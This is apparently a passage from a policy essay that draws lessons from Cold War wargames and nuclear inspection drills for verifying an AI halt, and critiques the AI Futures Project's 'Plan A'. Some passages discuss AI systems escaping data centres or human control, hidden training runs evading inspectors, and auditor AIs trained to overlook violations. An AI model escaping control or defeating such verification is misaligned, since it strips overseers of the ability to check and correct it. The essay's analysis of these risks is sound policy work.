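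Outsiders can't confirm this from the released record. The Pentagon has declassified the official report on the game but blacked out much of it, and War Room notes that the public version omits the findings and what they meant for real policy. Most of what outsiders know comes from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Both were in a position to know what happened, but they were also close to the project, and Karber described the game in a 2022 interview, almost forty years after it took place.

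Launch on warning did not disappear. Blair (2014) describes it as an accident-prone policy that the US adopted first and the Soviet Union copied, and American presidents kept the option after the Cold War. Limited nuclear use also remained in NATO's exercises. In the script for an exercise that November, which the National Security Archive (2016), a research group in Washington, obtained and published, commanders ask for permission to use a few nuclear weapons, then ask to use more when these fail to stop the enemy. The script was for practising procedures, not stating strategy, and its writers may never have heard of a secret American game. Still, these ideas remained in the plans even if Proud Prophet removed them from Weinberger's thinking. It is easier to believe Bracken's more modest claim that Weinberger learned how unprepared the US was for a crisis because nobody really understood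 how one would develop.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to a real war. The "Soviet" players were Americans, so their response shows only that American experts on Soviet plans did not expect Moscow to behave as American strategy required, though that was worth knowing. One game also cannot show how often limited strikes lead to general war. In a more recent American game about a war with China, which the organisers ran 15 times to find out what makes nuclear use more likely, three runs ended in general war.

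MIRI's draft treaty has its own series of steps against a suspected cheat, from a complaint through a challenge inspection and sanctions to sabotage or bombing. A government might sabotage one data centre rather than twenty to show restraint. The targeted government might see this as the start of a campaign to destroy its whole AI industry, and a hotline call saying otherwise might look like part of the plan. Organisers could test for such misreadings in a game by having the target team write down what it thinks each step means before the other side explains itself. If several groups misread a step, it is a poor signal.

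The lower steps are much less like a nuclear war. Complaints and inspections take days or weeks and don't damage the other side's ability to respond, so a government that is unsure what they mean has time to find out. The nuclear comparison fits better near the top, where one nuclear-armed country might bomb another's facilities.

### Why players held back

Weinberger's final order was not typical of American players. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of Cold War games and found senior US officials reluctant to use any nuclear weapons. Surveys had cast doubt on whether the American public rejects nuclear weapons on principle. In a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, Pauly pointed out that the public does not decide whether to launch them. He therefore looked at what elite players chose and how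 they explained it.

The players' explanations help to separate competing theories about why officials hold back from using nuclear weapons. If officials held back only because they feared nuclear retaliation, they might feel free to use nuclear weapons against a country that had none. Players did fear retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better, and those reasons can apply against any opponent.

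Wargame records may leave out some of the players' motives. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports that many of RAND's wargamers in the 1950s had fled or lived through the Second World War, and that they mostly did not take nuclear war lightly. If such players seldom voiced moral objections, notes of their discussions will make them look more coldly practical than they were.

Pauly's finding fits the historical record. In *Article Review 120*, a review of the study, Ludvik (2019) notes that Truman is the only U.S. leader to have used nuclear weapons. But a match with decades of peace is little evidence of what leaders would do in a war they were losing. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so there is nothing to compare the games with. They think a game played only once or twice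 is mainly useful for showing how and why players reach their decisions, which makes the discussion afterwards essential. They also say that governments' public statements overstate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the opponent believes it.

This may help explain why Proud Prophet ended so differently. Its blue team was testing a doctrine in which nuclear use was already the next step when conventional defence failed. A prepared plan can make a drastic act feel like following procedure. This explanation is only a guess, because Proud Prophet's findings remain secret and the games differed in many other ways.

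Ordering a halt and attacking someone who breaks it are drastic options, and the reasons Pauly's players gave apply to both. A president considering a shutdown of frontier AI may fear that a rival will pull ahead or that voters will not forgive a false alarm. Advisers will probably suggest something milder, such as withdrawing one model. These are good reasons to expect delay. Similar reasons might stop a government from bombing a foreign data centre. That would be reassuring if the government wrongly suspected a violation, but it makes the treaty's threat of force as a last resort hard to believe.

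A leader who does nothing in a nuclear crisis leaves the weapons unused, but a leader who does nothing in an AI crisis may let a dangerous training run continue. The caution that kept Cold War players away from catastrophe could therefore bring one closer, if supporters of a halt are right about the danger. One response is to change the default. Under the monthly permit rule, for example, a large cluster stops unless inspectors renew its permit, so no leader has to choose the drastic option on a particular day.

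Officials might also find a halt much easier to order than a nuclear strike. Turning off computers does not directly kill anyone, and a government can turn them on again. Officials have no memory comparable to Hiroshima that would make them hesitate to shut down a data centre. Pauly's study can't show whether they would find a halt easier to order, so exercises would have to put the choice to them directly.

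### Able Archer 83 and the frightened audience

The NATO script from November 1983 was for Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of manoeuvres. The series included an airlift of 19,000 American troops to Europe, so Soviet observers saw real troop movements as well as staff messages about an imaginary war.

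Soviet leaders were already nervous. Under a programme named "Nuclear Missile Attack", the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its agents to focus mainly on Western plans for a first strike. Each superpower had reason to fear such a strike. According to declassified American studies that Blair discusses, a few Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and cut off its means of ordering a reply. The Soviet Union had similar fears, and built deep command bunkers and a system to automate retaliation. An exercise would also be good cover for a surprise attack, since the preparations for both look much alike.

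Several records suggest the fear was real. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) presents Soviet documents in which senior military, intelligence and political figures worry, "to varying degrees", about a first strike under cover of the exercises. In a January 1989 memo quoted by the National Security Archive, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence officer, reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert in response to Able Archer. The alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots asked what might have happened if the US had started taking precautions of its own. Soviet commanders looking for confirmation of a first strike could have found it in those precautions.

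Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode for the White House, concluded that the US might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) describes how the National Security Archive won the release of the board's secret report after twelve years. Sceptics quoted by the Archive in 2013 dismissed research on the war scare as an "echo chamber" of writers citing the same thin evidence. A reply to them on the History News Network concedes that nothing shows a Soviet launch was imminent, but argues that the tension of those months made war through miscalculation more likely.

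The sceptics' complaint about thin evidence is weaker now, because the board's report, many of the Soviet documents and the Perroots memo all became public after 2013. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that defence intelligence officials said they had lost the memo, and that State Department historians then found a copy in a CIA file. The new records make it hard to maintain that nobody in Moscow was worried, but they do not show that Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming that week. The alert in one air army could have been a precaution by commanders who thought an attack unlikely. Slate's term "near miss" is therefore stronger than this evidence supports.

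American intelligence was slow to accept even the milder version. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, passed on documents showing that Soviet officials saw the exercise as a possible prelude to attack. For more than a year the CIA's leaders dismissed the war scare as propaganda meant to stir up anti-American feeling in Western Europe. Reagan took it more seriously. According to records published by the National Security Archive, he concluded that "maybe they are scared of us" while his intelligence agencies remained divided, and said he would like to discuss it with Soviet leaders face to face. NATO had designed Able Archer to practise procedures, but its most valuable lesson came from the reaction of Soviet officials, who were not meant to be participants.

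Rehearsals for a halt could frighten a rival too. A discussion among officials is unlikely to, but a live drill might. If the US practised sabotaging data centres, Chinese intelligence might be unable to tell the rehearsal from an attack until it was over. Even if an American company ran a harmless shutdown drill, moving its work to a backup site and turning off thousands of chips for a day, a suspicious observer might think it was hiding a training run.

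Governments could announce such drills in advance and invite observers, as arms controllers have done when rehearsing inspections. But openness would show a potential cheat which weaknesses the organisers were worried about. Weinberger kept his part in Proud Prophet secret partly to avoid alarming Moscow, but secrecy works only until somebody leaks. Announcing the drill and keeping the detailed results private might be a reasonable compromise.

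The danger is probably smaller for AI than it was in 1983. Soviet leaders feared an attack that could kill them within minutes, so waiting for more information seemed risky. A government that suspects a hidden training run can usually spend a few days investigating. It would have much less time if the drill looked like a large cyberattack, particularly one that might disable its military.

### The limits of the nuclear comparison

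Umpires in a nuclear game may misjudge how a government will react, but they know roughly what a warhead does to a port. An umpire in an AI game might have to decide what a system that nobody has built could do, whether it could escape a data centre, and how quickly it would become dangerous. Experts disagree about all of this, so two competent umpires could give the same players very different crises. A frightening result might then depend more on the umpire's assumptions than on the officials' plan.

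Nuclear strategists also assume that an opponent has something to lose. Rostow was right to assume this of North Vietnam, though he misjudged what it valued most. If a crisis involved an AI system acting outside anyone's control, players would not know whether threats or signals of restraint meant anything to it. The Cold War games are a better guide to how governments would treat one another during such a crisis than to how the system would behave.

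The games also covered short periods. A SIGMA game usually represented two to four months, which suited the question of whether bombing would make North Vietnam negotiate. A moratorium on AI might have to last for decades, through elections, recessions and improvements in technology. A four-day game is a poor test of whether governments would bear the economic cost for that long, especially since the players lose no real money.

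## What have arms controllers learned by rehearsing inspections?

An inspection drill sends real inspectors into a real building to test whether they would find hidden chips, which wargame umpires can only guess. Arms controllers have run such drills since the 1960s because they reveal problems that people tend to miss when they only discuss inspections, such as seals that peel off a painted wall or a safety rule that cuts a visit short.

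Inspectors have to learn enough to be confident that the host is keeping its promises, and the host has to stop them from learning anything else. In nuclear disarmament, the host would be letting foreigners near its warheads, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help states without nuclear weapons build their own. Owners of AI data centres would worry about exposing their trained models and their customers' data. More access should make inspectors more confident but also expose more secrets. Planners cannot work out the size of this trade-off on paper, and in 1967 the US government tried to measure it.

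### Real bombs and fakes

The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up Project Cloud Gap in 1963 to test whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, it culminated in Field Test 34 (FT-34). The US had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000, and both countries would destroy warheads to obtain the uranium. The organisers wanted to know whether inspectors could tell that the warheads were real, and how much they would learn about their designs.

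From June to October 1967, teams of inspectors, nearly all of them active-duty military officers, followed weapons through dismantlement at four American plants. The weapons included 40 real ones due for retirement and 32 fakes. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) gives the results for four levels of access, each broader than the last.

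| What inspectors could examine | Real weapons identified | Fakes identified | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside of the weapon | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also the view through access doors, with a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also readings from more advanced radiation detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

The last column covers the whole process, including tours of the plants, and counts some items more than once. Without repeats, the lowest level exposed 33 items and the highest exposed 60.

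Even with X-rays, inspectors accepted 38% of the fakes. That rate depends heavily on how good the fakes were. The organisers designed most of them to pass at some levels of access and fail at others. One, a modified Hawk missile warhead, was meant to pass at all four. The organisers expected inspectors to catch none of the fakes at the lowest level and 75% at the highest. Inspectors also had to call a weapon real unless they had a reason not to, which raised their scores on the real ones. So the table cannot predict how often inspectors would catch a real cheat. A real cheat would, however, also design fakes to suit the agreed level of access.

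Some secrets leaked from unlikely places. Empty shipping containers, which plant staff treated as unclassified, revealed the dimensions of the weapons' nuclear cores. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from a work area after routine cleaning, and analysing it revealed classified information. The agency estimated that a purpose-built site, with masked weapons and standard tools, would cut the number of items exposed at the lowest level from 34 to one. But inspectors at that level would mostly be guessing, and at the highest level 59 items would still be exposed, because the X-rays revealed them. Similarly, a company that has never had foreign inspectors in its data centre may not know which cables or cooling pipes would reveal something useful to a competitor.

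### Managed access

Hosts try to control such leaks through managed access, an agreed procedure for letting outsiders into a sensitive site while limiting what they see. Britain and Norway have studied it together since 2007. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes their main exercise, in June 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played the inspectors. Swapping roles helped keep British weapon secrets out of the exercise and let each team experience the other's problems. A source of radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's core.

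The hosts searched the inspectors, covered sensitive equipment, and issued numbered notepads, which they checked before any notes could leave. They also insisted that their own staff take all the measurements, but they ran short of escorts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Even so, both teams finished with high confidence. The inspectors were satisfied that nobody had swapped the object at any point in the process, although they could not confirm that it had originally been a bomb.

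In December 2010 the planners tried a more difficult host. Britain played Torland at one of its own nuclear weapons sites, and the planners told its team to put security first and help only when asked. The hosts allowed four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that the inspectors took "the facility" to mean the room with the container in it, while the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing used up a good part of the visit. The inspectors completed their formal tasks but could not identify the routes by which someone might remove material, and they were much less confident in their findings than in 2009. A host can evidently keep to an inspection agreement and still leave the inspectors with little evidence. The host's attitude may not explain the whole difference from 2009, though, because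 the players and the purpose of the visit also differed.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concludes that ad hoc visits are unlikely to be very valuable, because a cautious host may restrict them so much. This is a problem for the challenge inspections in MIRI's draft treaty, since a short-notice visit to a suspected secret data centre would be an ad hoc visit. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance how many inspectors may enter, when the clock starts and which doors they may open.

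### Equipment that both sides trust

In the 1967 test, inspectors analysed samples of uranium and plutonium in laboratories that the host controlled. The organisers secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 sample operations, for example by substituting material or altering an instrument. The inspectors detected seven of these attempts, mostly because the organisers were unlucky or careless. For example, an altered instrument malfunctioned, and a technician mentioned in front of inspectors that someone had changed part of a machine the night before. The final team, three professional laboratory scientists, detected none of the 12 attempts against them.

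A detection rate of 4% could still deter a cheat who has to succeed many times. If each attempt carried the same independent risk, the chance of getting away with 20 attempts would be (180/187)²⁰, or about 47%. But these attempts were not independent, since the malfunctioning instrument accounted for three of the seven detections and the organisers got better at cheating as the test went on.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory. A host would probably object, because the inspectors' instruments might record its secrets. Britain and Norway instead designed a radiation detector together. Its electronics, known as an information barrier, compare the radiation with an agreed standard, show a green or red light, and delete the data. Inspectors can take components away and check them for tampering.

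They chose seals by a similar principle in 2010. The inspectors picked two sets at random from the host's supply, took one away for destructive testing, and kept the other in view for use on the container. A host who had tampered with some of the seals could not have known which ones the inspectors would test. The selection worked, but both teams lost sight of the seals at times on the way to the container, so someone could have switched them.

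Work on the jointly designed detector began in 2007. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the UK-Norway Initiative still called it a research tool. For AI, Barnett and colleagues suggest automated auditors, which are AI systems that could search a developer's work for prohibited activity while keeping that work private. In 2025 they gave this idea their lowest rating for readiness. Both governments would also have to confirm that nobody had trained the auditor to overlook something, which may be harder than checking a circuit board.

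### Chain of custody

Inspectors keep a chain of custody, a continuous record of where a checked item is and who could have touched it, so that they know it is still the same item. In 2009 the British inspectors put glitter in glue on each seal, photographed the random pattern, and later compared it with a new photograph. This worked well for checking seals, but some seals peeled off the walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.

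Germany and France organised two larger exercises at Jülich, Germany, for the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, held in September 2019. The NuDiVe documentation for the second, held in April 2022, is more instructive because the inspection failed.

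Experts from 11 countries took part in the 2022 exercise. After the simulated dismantlement of a warhead, the hosts suggested sealing the container of nuclear material in a different room than planned, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had checked that room for hiding places. For at least part of the time only one inspector was watching, and one of the two cameras failed for a few minutes. The terminal for the electronic seal also had technical problems, so the hosts brought in a spare that nobody had declared authentic. The inspectors concluded that they could not rule out that someone had removed material. The hosts were confident that nobody could have, but admitted that the misunderstanding was partly their fault.

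The evaluators thought many participants did not know the procedures well enough, partly because the pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand. A real inspectorate would train more. But an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that confidence "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes that exercise. If a data centre needed a fresh permit from inspectors every month, confusion like that at Jülich could shut down an honest operator, or tempt inspectors to sign for something they had not seen. The rules would need a way to recover from a broken chain of custody, such as a full recount.

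Counting can go wrong too. In 1967 inspectors tried to match the weight of the weapons going in with the weight of the parts coming out. The worst discrepancy was 800 pounds, which was only about 3% of the average weight of a batch but equalled 93% of the nuclear material recovered from one. A 3% error in a count of 100,000 AI chips would be 3,000 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about ten days. But chips are easier to count than scrap metal, because inspectors can check them one by one.

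### Disputes over ambiguous readings

All these exercises took place at sites the host had declared. In November 2014 the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty practised looking for a secret site. Forty inspectors with 150 tons of equipment searched 1,000 square kilometres of Jordan for evidence that the imaginary state of Maridia had tested a bomb underground (Mackby, 2015, *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*).

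The inspectors identified 29 areas of interest and gradually narrowed their search to two. Maridia had an innocent explanation for nearly everything. It said that the tremor was an earthquake, that radioactive xenon in the air came from a plant making medical isotopes, and that iodine in a quarry came from a groundwater study. It held up drilling equipment for days and, citing security risks, restricted access to the quarry. When a pipe cap came off in an inspector's hand, Maridia's senior representative threatened to bar the team from the site if anything similar happened again.

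The inspectors found xenon and argon underground at levels that one expert thought could be strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Maridia still denied everything. Under the treaty, inspectors may only report their findings, and the member states decide what they mean. The exercise ended before that decision. In the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, the head of the evaluation team called the exercise successful "on its own terms", but those terms were mainly about logistics and technique. A wargame could explore how governments would handle the accusation.

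An operator accused of a banned training run could offer similar explanations, such as weather forecasting or unusually heavy use of a permitted model. Inspectors would also have less time. The xenon isotope that inspectors looked for in the Jordan exercise has a half-life of 5.24 days, so about 16% would have remained when the inspection phase began, two weeks after the supposed explosion. A data-centre operator could erase its records in minutes, although removing thousands of chips would take much longer. This is a reason to keep instruments permanently in large data centres rather than rely on visits after an alarm.

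### Permitted and banned work on the same chips

Detectors can distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from other plutonium by its physical properties, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Trained models also complicate the chain of custody because, unlike with a warhead, someone can copy a model and leave the original where inspectors sealed it.

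A complete shutdown would therefore be much easier to verify than a partial one. Staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants used in 1967, doubted the value of FT-34 for a related reason. Their memo, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), points out that the American proposal depended on how much uranium and plutonium each country handed over, so it was "immaterial" whether the destroyed weapons were real. Similarly, if a halt required owners to switch off their chips, inspectors could count the chips and check the power supply without learning what anyone had used them for. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so its inspectors would have to know something about what the chips were being used for.

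Barnett and colleagues list ways to build a physical difference into the hardware. Governments could limit the connections between chips, or require chips that can run models but not train them efficiently. They rate the special chips as needing significant further work, and new designs would not affect the ordinary chips already sold. They rate data-centre inspections as ready, but consider only technological hurdles. The electronic seal that gave trouble at Jülich was also established technology, which international nuclear inspectors use heavily.

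FT-34 would be a good model for a data-centre drill. Organisers could run permitted jobs and disguised training runs on a real cluster and give several teams of inspectors different levels of access. They would record how often each team was right and how many company secrets it learned. Some sessions should involve no cheating, to show how often inspectors accuse an honest operator.

### Rehearsing with a rival

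A workshop on AI and international security, held by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended joint exercises. The workshop paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), lists tabletop exercises and collaborative red teaming, in which people work together to find a system's weaknesses, among the measures that could make states more predictable to one another. Such measures are often voluntary and can start small, which suits governments that are not ready to sign a treaty. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states often resist security agreements that require them to reveal much about their capabilities.

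Most of the inspection exercises above involved one country or close allies, but the Jordan exercise is an encouraging exception. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the US all took part, although none of them had ratified the treaty. Rivals can evidently practise inspections before they are obliged to allow them. American and Chinese teams might begin in a mock data centre with old chips and no valuable models, much as Norway used cobalt in place of plutonium. They could then swap roles. This would let them find disagreements over terms such as "facility" while little is at stake.

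Joint exercises could also make the participants too comfortable. The UK-Norway Initiative distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's motives, from confidence, which rests on evidence. It warns that familiarity can lead inspectors to mistake one for the other. In 2009 the two teams became friendlier as the work went on. American and Chinese inspectors who got on well might feel reassured without being any better at finding a hidden training run. The organisers should therefore sometimes tell the host team to cheat.

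## What does a written scenario reveal about a plan to stop AI?

An inspection drill starts after two governments have agreed to let inspectors in. A written scenario can also cover how they reached the agreement and what happens to it over the next ten years. The most ambitious scenario about slowing AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence and was mainly a prediction. In July 2026 the group published a plan, written as a story that runs to 2040.

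### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, explains how to scrutinise a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company in the story could make billions by moving its research abroad, the writer must either have it move or explain why it stays.

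Scenario planning, as Shell practised it, compares plans across several futures, whereas scenario scrutiny looks for a single future in which one plan works. Failing to find such a future is therefore more informative than succeeding. The AI Futures Project compares the finished story to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but which is not in itself a reason to hire the builder.

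Asking what happens next shows when a plan is only a slogan. One aim the group criticizes this way is beating China to AGI. If the US got there a year early, it could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, selling them access or simply getting richer, and the slogan doesn't specify which. A call for a halt can be just as vague. If Washington and Beijing banned large training runs tomorrow, someone would have to decide within days whether a company could finish a nearly completed run and what its researchers could still work on.

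Asking about equilibrium exposes hopeful assumptions about people. Countries that sign an AI agreement would otherwise have been racing, so they are probably looking for ways out of it. The same question can show that a measure misses the main problem. If a company suspects its best system is misaligned but has a Chinese competitor two months behind, a law that makes developers pay for harm does little to help it decide whether to shut the system down. If supporters reply that the law was only meant to help a little, the group suggests asking how much they had to change the story before the law made a difference.

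Writing the scenario changed the group's own plan. The writers wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement needed verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story, and moved verification up their list of real-world priorities.

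The missing technology was no secret, since MIRI's researchers graded the readiness of such measures the same year. The story added a deadline for it. A list of recommendations can include both a pause and better verification for years without anyone noticing that the verification has to be finished before the pause can start. This lesson holds even if nothing else in the story comes true, so it is more reliable than most of what a scenario contains.

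The group admits that a story follows one path, doesn't show how confident its writers are in each detail, and can make them overconfident. A reader of the post objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be unrealistic. The group accepts that people don't always act in their own interests but wants writers to explain why when they don't. The rule is sensible, but a writer can invent a reason for almost anything. A wargame partly guards against this because somebody else plays the opponent.

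### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send auditors to check.

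They then look for the chips that companies have already sold. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a large power plant can produce, which makes them hard to hide. Sales records lead to many of the others. By the scenario's estimate, the search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

Owners then move these chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to develop. Dave Friedman, a critic of the plan, is much less optimistic. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track.

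With the chips monitored, both countries cap how capable AI may become. They raise the cap at the same rate from the early 2030s until the middle of the decade, when they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Companies run huge numbers of these AIs inside guarded data centres, partly to do alignment research. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

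Plan A is therefore looser than the halt in MIRI's agenda. It bans the fastest kind of progress, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves, but allows slower progress for most of the period. It also has two unusual rules: companies must publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices and laggards can catch up, and each country must make its new chips easy for the other to destroy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes two ways to make the chips easy to destroy. A country could give its rival a kill switch, or it could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

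### The chips nobody finds

The authors assume that each government will cheat as much as it can. A government that kept 1.5% of its chips out of the deal could secretly train a forbidden model with them. The project would be slow, with few chips for experiments or training, but it would never have to stop at the ceiling. Alexander reports that the authors estimate such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal should therefore achieve its purpose before then.

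How much hardware 1.5% represents depends on whose chips are counted. The scenario has about 200 million chips in the world at the start of 2029, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, and 1.5% of those would be 3 million. But the secret Chinese project in its side story uses about 500,000, according to a reply from the AI Futures Project to a reader. That is 0.25% of the world's chips, though it would be 1.5% of China's if China owned a sixth of the total. Someone who quotes the 1.5% without saying whose chips it refers to could misjudge the size of the threat by a factor of six.

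A reader asked why a secret project would take more than ten years to reach superintelligence when the open projects had been about a year away. The group answered that progress depends heavily on computation. In the scenario, about 100 million chips do AI research before the deal, 200 times as many as the secret project's 500,000.

The formula for hidden clusters, *T* = log *R* ÷ log *g*, gives a rough check. If a secret project has 200 times too little computation (*R*) and better methods cut the amount needed threefold each year (*g*), it catches up in 4.8 years (*T*). Holding it off for ten years requires keeping the yearly gain below 1.7-fold. With 30 times too little computation, it would catch up in 3.1 years, and the yearly gain would have to stay below 1.4-fold to delay it for ten. The paper uses a more elaborate model, and some improvements work only on very large clusters, which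 would slow a small project down. The ten-year delay still seems to depend at least as much on slowing research as on finding chips.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The team also expects detection to improve. In the story, better lie detectors and monitoring make everyone confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. A lie detector that works on officials would help, but nobody has one now, so a government deciding whether to sign could not count on it.

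### How long the deal might last

Friedman reports that the scenario's authors individually gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that in their analysis the agreement had about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Other estimates from the group are broadly similar. According to Rodriguez and Cox, by late July the authors' range was 5–20% for the broader target of Plan A "or something like it". In a comment on a review of the plan, someone who appears to be a member of the team put the chance of the deal dissolving or becoming significantly degraded by 2040 at about 50%.

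The same comment gives a secret project only about a 10% chance of building AI that matches top human experts by 2040 without being detected. By the group's estimates, the deal is therefore far more likely to fail because governments stop supporting it than because a secret project evades inspectors. Better inspections would still help, since governments that suspect cheating can stop supporting the deal, but they would not remove most of the risk.

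These numbers are judgements made separately from the story, which can't supply probabilities, but they are useful for comparing plans. A 48% chance of failure in ten years equals a steady risk of 6.3% a year. At that rate, a halt would have only about a one-in-five chance of lasting 25 years. The real risk would probably vary. It might be highest just after an election, or fall once officials and companies had built careers and businesses around the deal.

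Astral Codex Ten cites two arms-control agreements as warnings. The START treaties between the US and Russia limited nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the latest one in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years in practice before the US withdrew following a change of president. Both agreements broke down without inspectors discovering a secret arsenal.

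Two examples are too few to show how long such agreements usually last, and others have lasted longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, despite North Korea's departure. It has nearly 200 members, so one government leaving does not end it. Like START, Plan A has two indispensable members, and either one alone could end it.

In the interview, Kokotajlo prefers to compare the deal to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials of two countries that distrusted each other worked together daily against a common danger. Such contact could resolve disputes that a treaty's drafters had not foreseen. But the alliance broke up soon after Germany's defeat, and cooperation on AI might weaken in the same way if, after several quiet years, people came to believe that the danger had passed.

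### What the story takes for granted

The authors applied their second question to every country except the US. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while China and everyone else follow their own interests, including by trying to thwart the plan. This is partly reasonable in advice to an American president, since an adviser may assume that the advice will be followed when describing what it would do.

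However, a halt has to survive many decisions by many people. Between 2029 and 2040 the US would hold at least two more presidential elections. In the story, by the second election only 8% of Americans have paid jobs and most people live on a government dividend. Any candidate could promise to scrap the deal with China. Friedman also objects that a president can't simply issue the necessary orders, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. He argues that someone writing a story to test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy depends on.

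Readers found other places where the characters ignored their incentives. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that the candidates in the 2028 election compete to propose increasingly drastic action on AI, but none offers to take over the unpopular AI companies. The commenter thinks that would be the easiest promise to sell, and doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

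Friedman mainly criticizes the bargain itself. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Monitoring cannot fix this, because it shows whether a country is keeping its promises, not whether it still wants to. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse.

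The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, answers such objections in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* by arguing that political deals often look hopelessly naive until the mood suddenly changes. In January 2020 few people expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars. This is a good answer to anyone who calls the deal impossible, but it doesn't show that a crisis would produce this deal rather than, say, a faster race, which would also be a natural response to fear. Kokotajlo has since moved somewhat towards gradualism, and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

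Some critics reject the premise that superintelligence could arrive by 2040. Mowshowitz agrees that if it won't arrive by then under any policy, the costs and controls of Plan A would be a serious mistake. Others accept the premise but think the plan's ceiling on AI capability is too high. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review argues that millions of expert-level AIs would escape human control within a few years, whatever the regulations. Someone apparently from the team replied by asking who would build the superintelligence, since legal research would be transparent and illegal research would be short of chips. The critic answered that so many brilliant minds would not stay within anyone's political order. The story can't settle this disagreement, because its writers chose what the AIs would do.

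### Research that slips past the rules

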